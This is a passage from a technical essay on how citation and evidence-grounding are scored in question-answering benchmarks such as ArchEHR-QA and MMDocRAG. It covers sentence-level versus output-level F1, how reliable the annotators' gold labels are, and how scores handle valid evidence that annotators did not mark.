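| UIC-AIHealth4All | 83.6 | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| Neural1.5 (seventh place) | 84.3 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| Yurt and colleagues, language model on one computer | 79.7 | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| AL-Smadi, three retrieval methods combined | 67.4 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
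| Yurt and colleagues, similarity threshold | 52.4 | 68.7 | 59.5 |
| Every possible link (calculated) | 6 | 100 | 12 |

The last row is an estimate based on the average lengths of the notes and answers, which imply a little over 19,000 possible links. Citing everything scores about 12 in Subtask 4, compared with about 44 in Subtask 2, so a high score is much harder to reach by citing indiscriminately. A classifier that Yurt and colleagues trained on the 20 development cases scored 8.3 on the test set, worse than linking everything.

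Jonker and colleagues won with a majority vote of three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted with worked examples from the development set. A single run of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no examples and strict instructions not to infer or generalize, did almost as well, scoring 81.2. The median score was 77.5. Each correct link adds roughly a tenth of a point at this level, so the 0.2-point gap between first and second place is two or three links.

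Most of the remaining errors are omissions. Judging by its precision and recall, the winning system made about 126 wrong links and missed about 294. Jonker and colleagues describe a typical case, in which their model found one source for a claim but missed another that listed warning symptoms in different words. Seven of the top eight teams had higher precision than recall, whereas in Subtask 2 all of the top six had higher recall.

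Some of the omissions were deliberate. Majeedi and colleagues had their model propose links, review them for weak ones, and then verify each by asking whether the answer sentence used that note sentence directly. They ran this process several times and kept a link only if at least half of the runs proposed it with an average confidence above 0.9. But as with output-level scores, a link is worth adding if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1, or about 40% here. If the model's confidence was roughly accurate, the 0.9 cutoff discarded many links that would have raised the score. Arvan and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind in development when they required three of five votes for a link instead of four. Recall rose by 4.2 points, precision fell by 2.4, and F1 rose by 1.3.

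Context also matters because answer sentences are not self-contained. In the last sentence of the ERCP answer, the clinician writes that the doctors removed the stones and stent during "this procedure", which only the previous sentence identifies as the second ERCP. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* reports that the Yale team first gave its models isolated answer sentences, then added the clinician's full answer so that the models could resolve such references. The team also added links that the models' vote had missed between sentences with very similar wording. This setup scored 88.8 on the development cases and 80.4 on the test cases.

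One result raises doubt about whether the official script simply counts links. Yurt and colleagues linked every answer sentence to every note sentence, which should give 100% recall under a simple count, but they report only 75.1% on the development set. They attribute this to the organizers' script, which they say calculates the metrics in a way that may seem counterintuitive, but a fault in how they ran it seems more likely. Their best method scored 25.7 on the development cases and 74.8 on the test cases. They suggest that the two sets differ in character, but that would not explain why the Yale team and Arvan and colleagues both scored higher on the development cases than on the test cases. The test scores, at least, are consistent with a simple count of links.

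### Why Subtasks 2 and 4 can't settle the question

It is tempting to compare Subtask 2, which uses an output-level score, with Subtask 4, which uses a sentence-level one. Here are seven teams with published scores for both:

| Team | Subtask 2, strict F1 | Subtask 4, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural1.5 | 63.7 | 78.6 |
| OptiMed | 63.2 | 80.3 |
| UIC-AIHealth4All | 62.9 | 79.8 |
| Yale-DM-Lab | 61.9 | 80.4 |
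| HealthNLP_Retrievers | 60.2 | 76.9 |
| BIT.UA-AAUBS | 58.8 | 81.5 |
| sebis (Yurt and colleagues) | 51.6 | 74.8 |

Every team scored higher on Subtask 4, by 15 to 23 points, but this doesn't show that sentence-level scoring is more lenient, because the tasks differ. In Subtask 2, a system has to decide which parts of a note matter for a question, and to agree with annotators about which are essential and which merely useful. In Subtask 4, the clinician has already made that decision in writing the answer, and the system only has to find the source of each statement. The test sets also differ, with 47 cases in Subtask 2 and 147 in Subtask 4. The tasks seem to require different skills too, since the winner of Subtask 4 has the second-lowest Subtask 2 score in the table.

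To isolate the effect of the scoring level, an evaluator would have to score the same citations twice, once by answer sentence and once by case. This would be easy with Subtask 4 submissions, because the evaluator could pool the citations from all the answer sentences in a case and compare them with the pooled gold citations. None of the ArchEHR-QA papers discussed here reports how far the two scores differ in practice. Any team could measure the difference on the 20 development cases, which come with both kinds of labels.

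### When the two scores disagree

What can be worked out without such data is how the scores can differ. Suppose two systems assign citations to the clinician's five sentences about the ERCP:

| Answer sentence | Gold | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ERCP was for placing a stent | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2. The stent was to drain a blockage | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 3. Liver function did not improve | 5 | 7 | 3 |
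| 4. Stones and sludge had blocked the stent | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 5. The doctors removed the stones and stent | 7 | 1 | none |
| **Sentence-level F1** | | **0** | **0.44** |
| **Output-level F1** | | **1.00** | **0.29** |

System A cites the right evidence but attaches it to the wrong answer sentences. Its pooled set is {1, 5, 6, 7}, the same as the gold set, so its output-level F1 is 1 even though all five of its links are wrong. A reader checking whether sludge had blocked the stent would find the sentence about inserting the stent instead.

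System B has four links, of which the first two are correct. There are five gold links, so its sentence-level F1 is 4/9, or 0.44. Both correct links cite note sentence 1, so they count only once at the output level. The pooled set is {1, 3, 4}, which shares only one sentence with the gold set, and F1 is 2/7, or 0.29. The sentence-level score is higher here, although people often think of it as the stricter one.

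The exact relationship is as follows, provided that the output-level gold set consists of all the evidence sentences in the gold links:

- A perfect sentence-level score guarantees a perfect output-level score. If each answer sentence cites exactly what it should, the pooled citations must match too. System A shows that the reverse is false.
- An output-level score of 0 guarantees a sentence-level score of 0, because an answer that cites no gold evidence at all can't have any correct links.
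- Between these extremes, the sentence-level F1 can be higher only if the reference answer cites some evidence sentence more than once.

If each gold evidence sentence belongs to only one answer sentence, the sentence-level F1 can't be higher than the output-level F1. Every correct link then involves a different evidence sentence, so there can't be more correct links than correct sentences in the pooled set. There are as many gold links as gold sentences. The system has at least as many links as different cited sentences, and more if it cites the same sentence for more than one answer sentence. The sentence-level F1 therefore has a numerator that is no larger and a denominator that is no smaller.

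The reference answers in ArchEHR-QA seldom cite the same sentence twice. The 147 test notes contain about 1,115 essential sentences, and an answer is supposed to cite each of them. If the clinicians did so, at most about 105 of the 1,220 gold links (9%) are repeats, and some of those may cite supplementary sentences instead. Over the whole test set, the sentence-level score would probably be the lower of the two for almost any system. Reversals like System B's are more likely in single cases, and they matter most to someone who reads results case by case or works with a dataset whose answers cite the same source sentence repeatedly.

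The number of repeats depends partly on how the writer divides the answer into sentences. The clinician could easily have combined the first two sentences into one, saying that the doctors recommended ERCP to place a stent, which would drain the blockage. With the same claims and evidence, the reference would then have four links instead of five and no repeats, and System B's sentence-level F1 would drop from 0.44 to 0.29, the same as its output-level score.

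The condition about the gold set also matters, because ArchEHR-QA's strict output-level score uses the essential sentences, which don't always match the clinician's citations. Soni and Demner-Fushman describe a case of a man whose aortic aneurysm had ruptured. The clinician's answer cites note sentences 1, 2 and 3, but sentence 3, which mentions that his heart stopped twice during surgery, is only supplementary. The clinician's own answer, or a system answer with exactly the same links, would have a sentence-level F1 of 1 but a strict output-level F1 of 0.8.

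### Which level to use

Sentence-level scoring suits any use in which someone will check a particular claim. A patient who reads that the stent was blocked and follows the citation needs the sentence that reports the blockage. Citing that sentence under some other claim doesn't help. An output-level score can't detect this failure, so it should not be the only evidence that readers can use an answer's citations to check its claims.

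Output-level scoring works well for checking whether a system found the key evidence. System B missed three of the four essential note sentences, including the one that explains why the patient needed a second ERCP. Its output-level recall is 0.25, the share of essential sentences it found, while its sentence-level recall of 0.40 understates the omission. Output-level scoring also suits a retrieval component that only returns a list. It suits comparisons between models that each write their own answers too, because the same gold set can be used for all of them.

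For a model that writes its own answer, a practical compromise is to report output-level recall together with the sentence-by-sentence check against the question's gold set, and to have people align a sample of the generated sentences. Even a small sample can reveal errors as severe as System A's. If a model attached a tenth of its citations to the wrong sentence, a random sample of 50 citations would include at least one of those errors about 199 times in 200.

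## How is the gold evidence marked, and how reliable is it?

The scores described so far all treat the gold set as correct. The ArchEHR-QA gold set came from three rounds of labeling, and the second and third each changed hundreds of labels.

In the first round, Soni, a clinical informaticist, and Demner-Fushman, a physician and computational linguist, labeled each sentence of a discharge summary by how important it was for answering the question. They then removed most of the paragraphs that had no relevant sentences. The remaining text is the excerpt that systems receive. In the second round, licensed clinicians hired through the company Centaur Labs revised the labels and wrote the answers. In the third, Demner-Fushman reviewed both and made the final changes.

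| Review | Labels kept, of 3,450 | Published agreement | Labels changed | Changed from essential to supplementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2,653 | 77.1% | 797 | 318 |
| Demner-Fushman | 2,874 | 84.7% | 576 | 323 |

The counts give slightly lower percentages than the published ones, 76.9% and 83.3%. Soni and Demner-Fushman may have averaged the agreement of individual cases.

In both reviews, the most common edit was changing a sentence from "essential" to "supplementary". The clinicians also changed 212 sentences from "essential" to "not relevant". The 134 cases ended up with roughly 690 supplementary sentences, nearly half of which were labeled essential until the final review. Whether an answer must cite a sentence or merely may cite it therefore depends, for hundreds of sentences, on one reviewer's last decision.

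The case of the ruptured aortic aneurysm shows how reasonable choices can differ. The sample answer on BioNLP's task page cites the same two essential sentences as the clinician's answer, but it cites note sentence 8 instead of the clinician's supplementary sentence. Sentence 8 reports that the wound is healing well, and the final labels mark it as not relevant. It helps someone worried about the patient's recovery, but the clinician's version of the question is only about why the surgery was necessary.

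### What the agreement figures are worth

Agreement of 77% or 85% is weaker evidence of reliability here than it would be if two people had labeled the sentences independently. The reviewers could see the existing label and only had to decide whether to object to it. If a sentence could reasonably be either essential or supplementary, a reviewer might accept whichever label it already had. The figures therefore measure how often reviewers accepted a label, which may be more often than they would have chosen it themselves.

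The final reviewer had also helped make the first labels, so the third round was not independent. The reviews also could not test the decision to remove paragraphs, because the 3,450 labels cover only the sentences kept in the excerpts.

Some agreement also happens by chance, because more than half of the sentences are not relevant. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

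Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if two people assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. With the final proportions (26% essential, 20% supplementary and 54% not relevant), $p_e$ is about 0.40. The counts in the table give a kappa of about 0.61 for the clinicians' review and 0.72 for the final one. These values are rough because the proportions changed from round to round. Kappa also doesn't correct for the influence of seeing the earlier labels.

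Independent annotation can reveal disagreements that someone reviewing a colleague's finished work might miss. In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, two annotators worked separately on ten hospital reports, using the same guidelines and list of questions. On the 443 questions both completed, 92.1% of their final answers agreed. But only one annotator considered another 139 questions, 24% of the total, relevant to the report. A reviewer could easily have accepted many of these whether they were included or left out.

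Annotators in other datasets also disagree about which material is necessary and which is merely useful. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of medical diagnosis, has physicians label each diagnostic step as essential, optional or unnecessary. Their exact agreement was 75.2%, and most conflicts were between essential and optional. In *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers*, at least three clinicians judged each statement in a machine-written answer. On average, 72% of the clinicians chose the majority label when it was "required", but only 47% did when it was "borderline".

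Models also confuse essential sentences with supplementary ones. *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) reports one team's results on the 20 development cases. The team's model labeled 129 of the 189 essential or supplementary sentences as one or the other, but chose the wrong label for 47 of those 129. The team suggests that this is partly because the distinction between the labels is ambiguous.

### How the 2025 revision changed the results

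During the 2025 competition, teams received scores based on preliminary labels. BioNLP told them that these should be "fairly close" to the final scores, to be calculated after the organizers reconciled the annotations, but for several teams the two scores were far apart. Soni and colleagues publish the results under both sets of labels, and the table below gives strict micro F1 and each team's rank by that score. The overall ranks are less useful for this comparison because the reference answers, which affect the other half of the overall score, changed at the same time.

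| System | Sentences cited (calculated) | F1, preliminary labels | Rank | F1, revised labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgHiTZ | 1,280 | 60.5 | 1 | 50.1 | 12 |
| LAILab | 1,260 | 60.4 | 2 | 53.3 | 7 |
| Neural | 1,250 | 59.3 | 3 | 56.0 | 4 |
| LAMAR | 960 | 56.9 | 6 | 58.8 | 1 |
| unibuc-sd | 810 | 53.8 | 8 | 58.4 | 2 |
| FK | 620 | 48.6 | 12 | 57.3 | 3 |
| Official baseline | 330 | 33.6 | – | 43.7 | – |

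The baseline gained ten points without changing a single citation. Its precision and recall show why. Both have the same numerator, the number of correct citations, so the size of the gold set follows from their ratio:

$$|G| = |C| \cdot \frac{P}{R}$$

On the preliminary labels, the baseline's precision was 71.6 and its recall 21.9, so the gold set of essential sentences was 3.27 times as large as the set it cited. On the revised labels, precision was 65.3 and recall 32.8, and the ratio was 1.99. The essential set therefore shrank by 39%, from about 1,080 sentences to about 660 across the 100 test cases. Other teams' scores give the same percentage. All but about 21 of the baseline's 237 correct citations were still essential after the revision, so its precision fell only slightly and its recall rose by half.

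Most of the sentences no longer marked essential were still relevant. By the same calculation with the lenient scores, the total number of essential and supplementary sentences grew by about 6%, from roughly 1,140 to 1,210, while the number of supplementary sentences alone rose from about 60 to 550. The preliminary labels were probably the first ones Soni and Demner-Fushman made, since the clinicians' review alone moved 318 sentences into the supplementary category.

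The revision hurt teams that had cited many sentences. ArgHiTZ cited about half of all the sentences in the test notes, and about 230 of its citations went from correct to incorrect. FK cited half as many sentences and lost fewer than 50 correct citations. All six teams that fell by four or more places had higher recall than precision on the preliminary labels, and all seven that rose by five or more places had higher precision than recall. Across all 24 teams, the rank correlation between the preliminary and revised results is 0.68, where 1 would mean an identical order. Only Neural was in the top five both times.

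Lenient scores were much more stable because in 2025 they counted essential and supplementary sentences alike. The same six teams had the highest lenient F1 before and after the revision, though their order changed slightly. Lenient scores would be less stable under the rule that ArchEHR-QA appears to have used in 2026, because a sentence that moves from essential to supplementary no longer counts toward recall.

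The revised labels are probably better. Clinicians had reviewed them, and the preliminary ones had nearly 11 essential sentences per case, which is a lot to cover in a 75-word answer. A system that cited every sentence would also have scored a strict F1 of about 59 on the preliminary labels, roughly level with the fourth-placed team, compared with about 40 on the revised ones. The preliminary scores were therefore a poor guide for teams deciding how many sentences to cite. They may also have led some teams to nominate the wrong system, because each team could submit up to three and had to choose its best before the revised scores were available.

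The labels of the development cases seem to have changed as well. The UTSA-NLP team's results imply 138 essential and 51 supplementary sentences in those 20 cases, while the averages that Soni and colleagues published after the competition imply 121 and 26. Development scores in papers from different years may therefore be based on different gold labels for the same notes, and they can be safely compared only if the same version of the labels was used.

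### How well would a person score?

Soni and colleagues don't report a human score for ArchEHR-QA, but the label counts give an upper bound on what its own annotators would have scored. If the preliminary labels were a system's output and the revised labels were the gold set, at most 660 of the 1,080 preliminary essential sentences could be correct. Precision would then be at most 61% and F1 at most 76. By a similar calculation, the clinicians' essential sentences would have an F1 of at most 85 against Demner-Fushman's edited version of them.

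Both figures are inflated because each later set of labels started from the earlier one. Someone who marked the evidence independently would probably score lower. The best systems scored 58.8 in 2025 and 63.7 in 2026, so they may be closer to human performance than their distance from 100 suggests. The 2025 systems also had to fit their citations into a short answer, a constraint the annotators didn't have.

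Direct tests of people are rare. An early one comes from Moraes, Baki and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Reference Spans*, who worked on a related task. Given a sentence that cites a scientific paper, the system has to find the sentences in that paper that the citation refers to. They asked three people to do this for 111 citing sentences and three papers, which had between 155 and 471 sentences each:

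| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3.2 | 23.8 | 5.7 |
| Person 2 | 7.8 | 47.6 | 13.5 |
| Person 3 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Best system | 12.9 | 25.6 | 17.2 |

Two of the three people scored lower than a system that mainly compared words and always chose three sentences. But Moraes and colleagues had deliberately given minimal instructions to avoid guiding people toward the right answers, and the two low scorers sometimes selected more than ten sentences. When the researchers replaced each of those long selections with the paper's title, because such a citation probably referred to the whole paper, the two scores rose to 21.5 and 19.5. This adjustment may overstate the participants' performance, since the researchers made it after seeing the results and the title was a fairly common gold sentence in the dataset. Still, one person's F1 quadrupled after this single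 change, which suggests that the original scores depended as much on the instructions as on anyone's ability to find evidence.

*SEER* (2025) has a newer human comparison, though its task is finding the words in a text that express an emotion, not question answering. Three crowd workers annotated each example, and many language models had a higher F1 against the gold annotations than the average worker. The benchmark also reports a "best" human score, which uses the worker annotation closest to the gold on each example. Only one model exceeded that score on short texts, and only slightly. On longer texts, the best human score was about 0.1 higher than the models'. The best score doesn't represent a real person, because nobody could pick the right worker each time without knowing the gold annotations. The average is a poor ceiling too, since the workers had no training for a fairly subtle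 task.

For question answering, the 71.6 that Dasigi and colleagues measured in 2021 is still a more useful reference point, although it applies to paragraphs in research papers. Measuring a proper ceiling for ArchEHR-QA would require several clinicians to select evidence independently, with the same instructions and without seeing the labels. The official script could then score their selections the same way it scores a system's.

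### Choosing the evidence unit

Annotators also need to know what size of text to mark. Sentences are quick to check, but they often depend on the sentences around them for meaning. In the aneurysm case, note sentence 9 reads "Packed with dry gauze and covered w/DSD." Only the sentence before it shows that it describes a wound. Annotators who consider the dressing important could reasonably differ on whether to mark both sentences or only one.

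Larger units avoid some of these decisions but change the score. The ERCP note has two paragraphs of four sentences each, with essential sentences in both. The sample system cited sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8, for a strict F1 of 0.5. If the unit were a paragraph, the same citations would cover both gold paragraphs and F1 would be 1. Citing only sentences 3 and 8, neither of which is essential, would also give an F1 of 1.

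A larger unit doesn't always raise F1, though. Suppose an answer cites all ten gold sentences, which are in one paragraph, and adds one wrong sentence from another. Its sentence F1 is 0.95, but its paragraph F1 is 0.67 because one of the two cited paragraphs is wrong.

*PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) compared retrieval of paragraphs and sentences using the same evidence. Its questions came from peer reviews of scientific papers, and the papers' authors highlighted the text that answered them. Questions had an average of 3.8 evidence sentences, and for 30% of them the evidence was scattered over different parts of the paper. The best of eight retrieval systems had a recall of 0.67 when it returned ten paragraphs and 0.38 when it returned ten sentences. Ten paragraphs contain much more text, so the gap overstates how much harder it is to find the right sentence. But adding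 the source paper's title to each paragraph usually improved the results, which suggests that missing context also makes retrieval harder.

#### Documents and snippets in FullCite

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, measured this difference for answers with citations. Their framework, FullCite, has a model follow each claim with the name of a document and a verbatim snippet from it. They scored the documents and snippets separately on three question-answering datasets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, BioASQ has biomedical ones, and ExpertQA covers 32 fields. Each cell below gives document F1, then snippet F1:

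| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, Qwen3-8B | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| Prompt only, Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 / 12.4 | 36.6 / 28.8 | 42.2 / 16.0 |
| Snippets matched to the source afterwards, Qwen3-8B | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
| Answer first, then retrieve evidence | 93.7 / 75.1 | 47.4 / 16.8 | 82.5 / 32.7 |

Document F1 was higher in all 21 comparisons that Yeginbergen and colleagues report, by 6 to 52 points. A model can evidently name the right document but quote the wrong part of it, and a benchmark that scores only documents would not detect this error.

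The size of the gap is harder to interpret because a cited document is scored as either right or wrong, while a snippet gets partial credit for the text it shares with the gold snippet. Choosing the right document can also be easy, since ASQA questions come with only 1.6 documents on average.

The gold snippets don't all come from people either. BioASQ already had human-marked evidence, but ASQA and ExpertQA identified only the source documents, so the team had GPT-5.4-mini extract the supporting passages. They first tested this on BioASQ, where the extracted passages had a token-overlap F1 of 85% against the human-marked ones. They then reviewed and refined the new snippets by hand, and discarded about 850 examples, mostly because the documents gave only background. The procedure is sensible, but the reviewers could see the model's choices, so it has the same weakness as ArchEHR-QA's reviews.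 The BioASQ results are the most reliable of the three, and they show a clear gap as well.

#### Are larger units better for models?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* that citing single sentences makes models perform worse. They divided documents into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and had four models write answers citing the chunks. Citation F1 was usually highest with chunks of four to eight sentences. For Llama 3.3 70B's statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, citation F1 was 0.37 with single-sentence chunks and 0.67 with eight-sentence chunks.

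This F1 is based on a language model's judgments of whether the chunks supported each statement, not on a gold set, so it doesn't show that larger units would improve gold matching. The precision measure also favors large chunks, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A chunk counts as correct if any part of it is relevant. If only one of eight consecutive sentences supports a claim, citing them as one chunk gives a precision of 1, while citing them separately gives 1/8.

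They reply that a model with precise sentence-level reasoning would have cited only the relevant sentence. But their main analysis leaves out statements that cite only one sentence, which are the cases where a model did exactly that. It also compares statements that cite eight or more separate sentences with statements that cite one block of eight, and the first group could easily contain more complicated claims.

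The recall results are better evidence for their argument, because the judge considered all of a statement's citations together. For the largest model, recall was highest with chunks of eight sentences and fell with chunks of 16. In one of their examples, the text names Alberic III in one sentence and describes the relevant family relationship in another, so citing only the first does not support the claim. Annotators could allow for such cases by marking both sentences or, where the text is full of pronouns and fragments, by numbering short passages instead of sentences.

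#### Laws and articles in FinRegQA-EU

*FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the existing divisions of legal texts as its citation units, with one citation F1 for naming the right law and another for naming the right article within it. Its questions come from the public question-and-answer pages of two European financial regulators. A program, rather than an annotator, extracts the gold set from the legal references in the regulator's official answer.

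One question is whether the EU's payment services directive requires extra identity checks when a customer pays an invoice from a credit line. The official answer cites Articles 97(1)(b), 4(5) and 4(3) of the directive, and an annex. One model answered correctly in 24 words but cited only Article 97(1)(b). Its F1 is 1 when citations are scored by law, but 0.5 when they are scored by article with the annex left out, because it cited only one of the three articles (a recall of 1/3).

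The published results give only one citation F1 for each model and don't state its level, so the difference between the two scores over the whole benchmark is unknown. The description of the method suggests that this F1 is the article-level score. It was 0.245 for the original model and 0.181 after the researchers fine-tuned it on preferred answers, yet language-model judges rated the fine-tuned model highest. That model cited about five references per answer, while models trained with other methods cited fewer than two. Rakhmasari and colleagues conclude that most of the additional citations were unsupported, and that the judges mistook a long list of references for good grounding. Their examples fit this explanation, but the low F1 alone shows only that the references were not in the official answer.

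## What happens when a model cites valid evidence that nobody marked?

If a fact appears in two sentences of a source and the annotators marked only one, a model that cites the other loses both precision and recall under gold matching. Suppose a patient asks why she needed dialysis, and the note has three sentences:

1. Her potassium was dangerously high on arrival, at 7.1.
2. Her kidneys had stopped producing urine.
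3. The first blood test showed a dangerously high potassium of 7.1.

The annotators marked sentences 1 and 2. These are the scores for four answers that differ only in their citations:

| Cites | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The second answer is as well supported as the first but scores half as much, and it would have scored higher with no citation for the potassium. A system that can't predict which of the two potassium sentences the annotators chose does best by citing both, which always scores 0.80. Citing one at random scores 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, for an average of 0.75.

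Marking every copy can lower the score of an answer that already cites enough evidence. If all three sentences are in the gold set, an answer that cites only sentences 1 and 2 has a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.80, although sentence 3 would add nothing.

Both problems occur in ArchEHR-QA's case of the ruptured aortic aneurysm. Sentences 1 and 2 of the clinical note both mention the rupture, and sentence 2 also mentions the tube graft that the surgeons used. Annotators marked both as essential, so a system that cites only sentence 2, for both facts, has a strict recall of 1/2. The instruction to find a minimal set of evidence doesn't resolve such cases. Arvan and colleagues told their model to call a sentence essential only if the answer would be unsupported without it. By that test, sentence 1 is not essential, because sentence 2 also reports the rupture. If two sentences were duplicates,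 neither would be essential, because the other would still support the answer.

Soni and Demner-Fushman print the clinician's answer to the same question, which has three citations and cites only sentence 1 for the rupture. In a task like Subtask 4, a system that linked that claim to sentence 2 instead, and got the other two links right, would have an F1 of 0.67. Its F1 would be 0.80 if it left the claim uncited and 0.86 if it linked the claim to both sentences.

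### Copies among the quotes in MMDocRAG

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such copies change citation scores. It used MMDocRAG, a benchmark in which a model answers a question about a long document and cites quotes from a list of 15 candidates. The candidates are text passages and images, including charts and tables. The score is the F1 between the cited quotes and the gold quotes.

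For 200 randomly chosen questions, they broke the reference answer into the separate facts needed to reach it, and recorded which of these facts each candidate establishes by itself. A strict copy gives the same value for the same entity as the gold quote. A loose copy supports the same conclusion with a different precision or scope, such as "about a third" for 33%. (These terms have nothing to do with ArchEHR-QA's strict and lenient scoring.)

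An AI model, Claude, did all of this annotation, following a written protocol. Two human reviewers then independently re-annotated 30 of the questions without seeing its labels. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.93). Of the 15 questions where Claude had found a strict copy outside the gold set, they confirmed 13 and considered the copies in the other 2 loose. They also both found copies in 2 of the 15 questions where Claude had found none.

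According to Claude's labels, an unmarked quote supplied a required fact on its own in 28.1% of the questions. Correcting for the errors that the reviewers found raises this to between 34% and 36%, but the correction depends on very few questions. The gold sets had other faults. In 46% of the questions, some gold quotes repeated one another. In 34%, the gold set included a quote, such as a table caption, that contained none of the required facts. In nine questions, a required fact appeared only in quotes that nobody had marked.

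### Three corrected scores

Yuan and colleagues scored the published outputs of 91 systems again, using three variants of the F1 score that they call A, C and R. As before, $C$ is the set of cited quotes and $G$ the gold set. Let $S(q)$ be the required facts that quote $q$ establishes by itself. All three variants use the same precision, which accepts any quote that is either gold or establishes a required fact:

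$$P = \frac{|C \cap V|}{|C|} \qquad \text{where } V = G \cup \{q : S(q) \neq \varnothing\}$$

They differ in how they calculate recall:

- Variant A keeps the original recall, $|C \cap G|/|G|$.
- Variant C counts a gold quote as found if the answer cites it, or if the answer's other citations cover every required fact in it. A gold quote with no required facts still has to be cited.
- Variant R counts facts instead of quotes. Recall is the share of the required facts that the citations cover, so captions and the like no longer matter.

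This leaves out that several quotes can also cover a fact jointly. In the dialysis example, the answer that cites sentences 2 and 3 rises from 0.50 to 0.67 under variant A and to 1 under C and R. If all three sentences are gold, the answer that cites 1 and 2 stays at 0.80 under A but gets 1 under C and R.

Yuan and colleagues treat variant C as the main correction and R as an upper bound. To see whether the corrections matter for comparing systems, they took the 65 systems with an original F1 of at least 0.5, which form 2,080 pairs, and counted how often the better system in a pair became the worse one:

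| Score | Mean F1, 91 systems | Pairs reversed, 65 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.533 | |
| Variant A | 0.552 | not reported |
| Variant C | 0.601 | 11.4% |
| Variant R | 0.627 | 16.5% |

Accepting valid unmarked quotes in precision accounts for only 0.019 of the 0.068 gain from the original score to variant C. The rest comes from recall. By Claude's labels, at least four in five of the citations that the original score counted as wrong were wrong; 11.4% were strict copies of a gold fact, or 19.1% with loose copies included. The original score was much less accurate on recall. The answer did not need about 60% of the gold quotes counted as missed, because 29.3% contained only facts that the answer had covered by citing a copy and another 31.0% contained no required fact.

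Some of the recall gain comes from repetition within the gold set rather than from unmarked evidence. If the gold set contains both a chart and a sentence that repeats the chart's value, variant C gives full recall to an answer that cites either one. Nearly half of the questions had gold quotes that repeated one another, so some of the reversals probably occur because the gold set requires redundant citations, not because it omits valid evidence. The published figures don't separate the two causes.

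### Why the original score favors long lists of citations

These are five of the systems that Yuan and colleagues scored again, with each system's rank among the 91 in brackets:

| System | Original F1 | Variant C |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.736 (1) | 0.790 (1) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned | 0.663 (5) | 0.785 (2) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.646 (9) | 0.697 (19) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.645 (10) | 0.695 (21) |
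| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 0.629 (20) | 0.765 (4) |

The Qwen models in the table, which MMDocRAG's developers had fine-tuned on the task, cited 1.5 to 2 quotes per question, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini cited about five. When the gold set contains several copies of a fact, the original recall rises with each copy cited, so a model that stops after one sufficient quote loses points. Under variant C, citing one copy earns the same recall as citing several. Citing more quotes also improves the chance of including the copy that the annotators marked, as in the dialysis example.

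GPT-4.1 stays first, but its lead over the next system shrinks from 0.054 to 0.005, which is close to a tie on 200 questions. Under variant R, the fine-tuned 72B model comes first.

The 11.4% share of reversed pairs is fairly robust. Resampling the questions gives a range of 8.5% to 14.8%, and using the human reviewers' judgments for the 30 questions they checked gives 10.2%. In 59% of the reversed pairs, the two systems had differed by at least 0.01 on the original score, so the reversals are not mainly between systems that were already tied. The share rises to 18.4% among the 34 systems that originally scored above 0.6, so the choice of score matters most at the top of the ranking.

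### How common is the problem elsewhere?

The rates for MMDocRAG may not apply to benchmarks where models cite only numbered sentences. In at least 63% of the valid citations that the original score counted as wrong, an image repeated what a text quote contained, or the reverse. Sentence-only benchmarks have no such pairs. MMDocRAG's candidates are also search results chosen for their relevance to the question, so the same fact tends to appear more than once in a list.

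How often a fact appears in more than one passage depends heavily on the type of source. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, used language models to break documents into single facts and check which facts recur in another passage of the same collection. The share of facts that recurred was 63.2% in companies' annual financial reports, 49.7% in patents, 25.1% in the US Code and 1.4% in Wikipedia.

But a low rate of exact repetition doesn't guarantee complete gold sets. FEVER uses Wikipedia, yet its annotators missed more than a quarter of the evidence. When Thorne and colleagues examined their baseline system's errors by hand, they found that for 21.85% of the claims, it had retrieved valid evidence the annotators had missed. Many sentences can support the same claim without repeating one another, as Akshay Kumar's film credits do.

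Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, found unmarked evidence for short answers too. They trained models to cite the document behind an answer from memory. For short questions, they counted a citation as correct only if it matched the single gold document. They had GPT-4.1 check the citations of their best 7-billion-parameter model on RepliQA, a dataset of questions about invented documents. In 7% of the examples, GPT-4.1 judged that the cited document supported the answer even though it wasn't the gold document. This figure is a share of all examples, while the 11.4% in MMDocRAG is a share of wrong citations, so the two aren't comparable. The 7% also depends on a single model's judgment. In another 6.2% of the examples, the citation matched the gold document but the answer was wrong.

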